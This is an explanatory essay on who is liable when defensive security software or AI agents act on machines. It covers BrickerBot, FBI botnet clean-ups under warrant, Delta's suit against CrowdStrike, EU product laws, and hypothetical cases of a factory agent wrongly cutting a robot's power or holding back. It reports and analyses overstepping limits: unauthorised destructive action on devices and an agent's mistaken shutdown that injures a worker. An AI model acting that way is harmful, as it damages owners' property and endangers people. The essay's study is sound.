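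Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* summarises an interview in which the developer described 84 routines for securing devices. BrickerBot supposedly erased a device's storage only as a last resort, when it could not protect the device. A defensive agent might reasonably follow the same order, if the devices' owners had asked it to.

These owners had not, and they suffered the damage. Electronic Design's *The IoT Botnet Wars* links BrickerBot to widespread outages at Sierra Tel, a Californian internet provider that needed nearly two weeks to replace its customers' modems. Other malware had also attacked the modems, so BrickerBot may not have caused all the outages. But a household that makes emergency calls through its modem is probably safer with an insecure modem than with one that doesn't work. F5 adds that destroying a device achieves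 nothing if the owner buys an equally insecure replacement.

The US government treated BrickerBot as an attack. ICS-CERT, its industrial security team, told owners in *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017) to change factory passwords and to test any countermeasure before installing it.

US law makes it a crime to damage a computer intentionally without authorisation, and defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. That definition has no exception for good intentions, so BrickerBot was plainly illegal. Patching a machine without permission is a harder case, because a working patch arguably improves a program's integrity. Whoever installed it would still be relying on a court to accept that argument.

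### Clean-ups under a warrant

The FBI has also sent commands to devices without asking their owners, but with a judge's permission. Since 2016, a federal rule has let one judge issue a warrant for infected computers anywhere in the country if they are spread over at least five court districts.

In December 2023 the FBI used such warrants against the KV botnet, a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers. Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using the routers to disguise attacks on American infrastructure and other targets. Most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer patched them. The FBI sent the malware a command to delete itself and blocked the routers from communicating with the rest of the botnet. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* announced the operation on 31 January 2024.

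An FBI agent's affidavit, which the Justice Department published, describes narrow limits on the FBI's operation. The FBI could contact only infected routers in the United States and could repeat its commands for 14 days. It did not ask to copy the owners' content or install software, and it would leave other malware alone. Before the operation, it tested the delete command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet.

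The second operation removed PlugX, malware that another group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to steal files from Windows computers. French police had gained access to the server that controlled it, and the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains that the FBI, working with the French, would send this command whenever an infected American computer contacted the server. The Justice Department says the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

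| | BrickerBot | KV botnet | PlugX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None | Warrants | Nine successive warrants |
| Action | Secure the device or destroy it | Delete the malware and block its traffic | Delete the malware |
| Known testing | None | Every Cisco and NetGear type found | The delete command |
| How to reverse it | Often impossible | Restart the router to remove the blocks | No method described |
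| Notice to owners | None | Up to 60 days after the operation | Delayed until January 2025 |

Owners could remove the KV operation's blocks simply by restarting their routers, but a power cut removed them too, so a router could become vulnerable again without its owner noticing. In April 2026 the FBI made more lasting changes to TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. It reset the routers' internet settings and closed the attackers' original way in. According to the Justice Department, owners could undo this with the reset button or through the settings page. This is probably the better compromise for a router, because the protection survives a power cut and a mistake is still fairly easy to correct.

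Nobody would want the deleted PlugX malware back, so the risk was that the command might damage something else. The FBI relied on its tests to rule that out.

After removing PlugX malware from people's computers, the FBI notified the owners, mostly through their internet providers and public announcements. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned in August 2024, under the first warrant, could have waited more than four months to hear. The FBI argued that early publicity would let the hackers change their malware. That is plausible, because the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that hackers tried to stop a different FBI operation, against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices. But the delay meant that an owner whose computer misbehaved in September had no reason to suspect the FBI.

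### What the judge doesn't have to ask

Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, considers the takedowns a success but objects to their legal basis. A judge reviewing a search warrant application asks whether there is probable cause to believe that a device contains evidence or tools of a crime. The judge hears only from the government and does not have to ask whether its commands to the device will work or what happens if they go wrong. Edgar also fears that a future government could use the same theory to delete other software it considers criminal.

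Edgar wants Congress to pass a specific law on clean-ups. It would allow them only if the device has been hijacked, voluntary measures have failed, and the operation won't interfere with the device's legitimate functions. Courts could get independent technical advice beforehand, and the government would have to audit each operation and report any mistakes. Voluntary measures can achieve a lot. In 2011 the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of computers infected with the Coreflood malware, and the providers told their customers. The number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000.

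Independent advice would matter most if the devices controlled physical equipment. The FBI tested what its commands did to a router, but it could not know what each owner had connected to it. A router in a small clinic might carry alarms from a patient monitor. This risk was probably small because the KV commands were mild. Restarting or reflashing the routers would have been much riskier, and laboratory tests on a router would not have revealed the danger to the clinic.

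Neither the two affidavits nor Edgar's proposal explains who would pay if a command broke something. A company whose agent repaired strangers' machines would have the same problem without the protection of a warrant. Private defensive agents should therefore act only on machines whose owners have agreed to their actions. Confirming consent can take some checking even inside one hospital, because the hospital may lease a scanner from a company that hasn't agreed to let anyone else change its software.

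### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines had agreed to run CrowdStrike's software, but it disputes what that agreement allowed. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. On 25 October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on claims including breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and selling a defective product. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike installed the update without staged deployment and without the airline's "knowledge or consent", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day, blaming Delta's negligence for the scale of the cancellations, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

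Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of Delta's case to continue on 16 May 2025. This included a claim of gross negligence, a more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake. Delta argued that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and the judge found this enough for the claim to proceed. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge as applying "indulgent standards". At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

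The trespass claim matters more for defensive agents because it concerns the limits of an owner's permission. CrowdStrike argued that its subscription contract authorised it to enter and update Delta's systems. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny, and the court found this allegation enough to support a claim of unauthorised access, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. If Delta wins on this point, a general permission to protect a computer may not cover every way of changing it. Vendors would be wise to list in the contract which actions an agent may take, on which machines and by what method.

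Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge dismissed the fraud and product liability claims, but Reuters reports that a narrower fraud claim survived.

The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage when CrowdStrike filed its annual report on 5 March 2026. In the report's *Commitments and Contingencies* section, the company wrote that it could not estimate its possible losses from the outage claims.

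### How a contract limits the bill

Even if Delta wins its whole case against CrowdStrike, it may recover little money. AirlineGeeks reports that the contract and Georgia law cap the damages, and Reuters reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expected at most "single-digit millions" of dollars. That would be less than 2% of Delta's losses if they were $500 million.

With such a cap, the customer agrees in advance to recover no more than a stated amount or only certain kinds of loss. Security companies have reason to insist on this, since one error can affect thousands of customers on the same day. In many places a cap does not protect a company that was grossly negligent, which makes a claim of gross negligence valuable to plaintiffs. But Kolochenko, an expert whom Security Management consulted, said that most security contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer who wins may spend more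 on lawyers than it recovers.

CrowdStrike still incurred about $178 million in expenses, after insurance, for the outage and related matters over the two financial years to January 2026. That figure includes legal and professional fees, so it does not show how much customers received.

A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, but people outside the contract can still recover nothing. Passengers whose flights Delta and other airlines cancelled had no contract with CrowdStrike, and some sued it for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and their appeal was pending in March 2026.

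### Three European laws

European law gives people outside the contract more help, mainly through three laws that take effect between 2026 and 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design products with digital elements securely, fix flaws during a support period and provide security updates. Where appropriate, a product must install those updates automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone them. The preamble contains an exception that is sensible for factory robots. The automatic-update requirement does not apply to products whose users would not reasonably expect such updates, especially in industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations.

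As Mayoral-Vilches explains, the act entered into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with the first report due within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The act covers robots and the security software that protects them, and it requires an outside body to assess intrusion prevention systems. It excludes medical devices and motor vehicles, which have their own EU rules, so it would not cover an infusion pump or the Jeep.

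Mayoral-Vilches objects that manufacturers have to demonstrate compliance only once unless they substantially modify the product, even though new attack tools can make an unchanged product insecure within weeks. Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous testing and repair by AI defenders such as the company's own Robot Immune System. The criticism is reasonable, because a certificate from 2028 would be weak evidence in a lawsuit about an attack in 2031.

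The new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates an injured person. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product through updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. No contract can remove this liability. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for work, so it would not have helped Delta.

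From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires new machines to have control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and to keep a record of changes to their safety software. If someone makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan, and it creates a new hazard serious enough to require new protective measures, that person or company takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that lets an agent write and install patches on its robots could therefore legally become their manufacturer.

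### The agent stops the wrong robot

Suppose a factory in an EU country buys a new robot and a new defensive agent in spring 2027. The robot is holding a 30-kilogram casting while a worker fits bolts to it. A technician logs in remotely to adjust another machine, and the agent mistakes this for an attack and cuts the robot's power. The gripper opens, and the casting falls and breaks the worker's foot. Four organisations might have to answer for the injury.

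| Party | Main duty | Evidence against it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Assess risks and keep workers safe | Risk assessment, the agent's settings, notice of the technician's visit | How much it may rely on the vendor's assurances |
| Robot maker | Make a machine that is safe when power fails | A test of the gripper, the instructions | Whether it had to foresee an agent cutting the power |
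| Security vendor | Supply an agent that is as safe as people may expect | Alarm logs, false-positive tests, warnings to customers | Whether one false positive is a defect |
| Model developer | Supply a model that is not defective | The exact model version, its inputs and outputs | When a general-purpose model counts as a defective component |

The claim against the robot maker is the easiest to prove. EU machinery rules already prohibit a machine from dropping what it is holding when the power fails. Engineers can cut the power again and watch the gripper. If it opens, the robot breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, and under the directive a court would presume that the robot was defective. The worker would not need to explain how the AI reached its decision.

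The factory chose to let the agent cut power while people were working near the robot. In many countries, workplace accident insurance would pay the injured worker without proof of fault and limit any lawsuit against the employer. If the worker can sue, their lawyers would ask whether anyone had checked what a sudden stop would do and whether staff could have overridden the agent in time. The drill records that Kang and colleagues recommend would be useful evidence for either side.

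The vendor's liability is less certain. Every detector produces false positives, so a court is unlikely to treat each one as a defect. The worker would have a better argument that the design was defective because it let the agent cut power to an occupied machine in response to one unusual login. The vendor might reply that it had told customers to keep such machines on an alert-only list, but that defense is weaker if automatic shutdown was on by default.

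If the vendor built the agent on another company's AI model, the worker could also claim against that company as the maker of a component. This claim is probably the hardest to win, because a model that occasionally misreads a login may be adequate for drafting reports, and its developer may have warned against using it to control machinery. The error may also be hard to reproduce, since the same model can give different answers to the same input and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time of the trial. The vendor should therefore record the model's version, inputs and outputs whenever the agent acts on a physical machine.

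The worker will not have most of this evidence at first. Under the directive, a worker who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order a company to disclose what it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If several companies are liable, the worker can recover the full amount from any of them. The companies can then dispute their shares, and the caps in their contracts may decide who ends up paying. No court has yet applied these rules to a defensive agent.

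In the United States, workers' compensation would usually pay the worker and bar a negligence suit against the employer, but the worker could still sue the other companies. State laws vary, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would make the claim against the model developer easier. It may be unclear whether the draft covers the robot, because the factory intended the agent to cut power during an attack, and the agent was wrong only about whether there was one. A final version should specify whether a mistaken but authorised action counts as unintended.

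### An agent that holds back

Now suppose the login really is an attack. The agent is 40% sure of this, and while it waits for more evidence, the attacker swings the robot arm into the worker. The attacker is to blame but may be in another country and impossible to sue.

The worker might again claim against the vendor. When a product is meant to prevent damage, the Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider its failure to do so, such as a smoke alarm's failure to sound. If a defect in the agent contributed to the injury, the attacker's part in it does not reduce what the vendor owes the worker. But the worker would have to show that the agent's delay contributed to the injury. If the arm moved two seconds after the login and the agent needed eight seconds to block a connection, acting at once would not have prevented the injury.

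The vendor's best defence may be that the owner told the agent to wait. Official guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions, so a factory that followed it could also argue that it acted reasonably. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had raised an alarm and nobody was on duty to answer it. It would also be weaker if the agent could have blocked the login without stopping the robot, since the need to hold back from a shutdown wouldn't justify failing to block the login.

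Who bears the factory's own losses depends largely on what the vendor promised. A promise to monitor a network is easier to keep than a promise to stop attacks. Some vendors accept limited responsibility for missed attacks. CrowdStrike, for example, offers customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, a warranty that covers certain breach costs, subject to conditions, and it has insured itself against the claims.

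Caps on damages can also affect how a vendor sets its agent. The earlier threshold rule weighs L_stop, the loss from a needless stop, against L_attack, the loss from an unchecked attack. A vendor that cares only about its own bill would replace each loss with the part it has to pay. If C is the most it can owe for one incident, and it would otherwise pay the whole loss, its threshold becomes

min(L_stop, C) / (min(L_stop, C) + min(L_attack, C))

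For the earlier office laptop, with losses of 1 and 9, the right threshold is 0.1. With a cap of 1, the vendor pays 1 for either mistake, so its threshold rises to 0.5 and the agent waits too long. For the bedside device, the losses are reversed and the right threshold is 0.9, but the same cap lowers it to 0.5, so the agent shuts the device down on far too little evidence.

Real vendors also care about their reputation, and a patient's claim may fall outside the cap, so the effect is probably smaller than this. But the owner knows better than the vendor how much harm a stopped machine would do, and bears most of the loss above the cap. The owner should therefore set the threshold for each kind of machine, and the contract should require the vendor to follow it.
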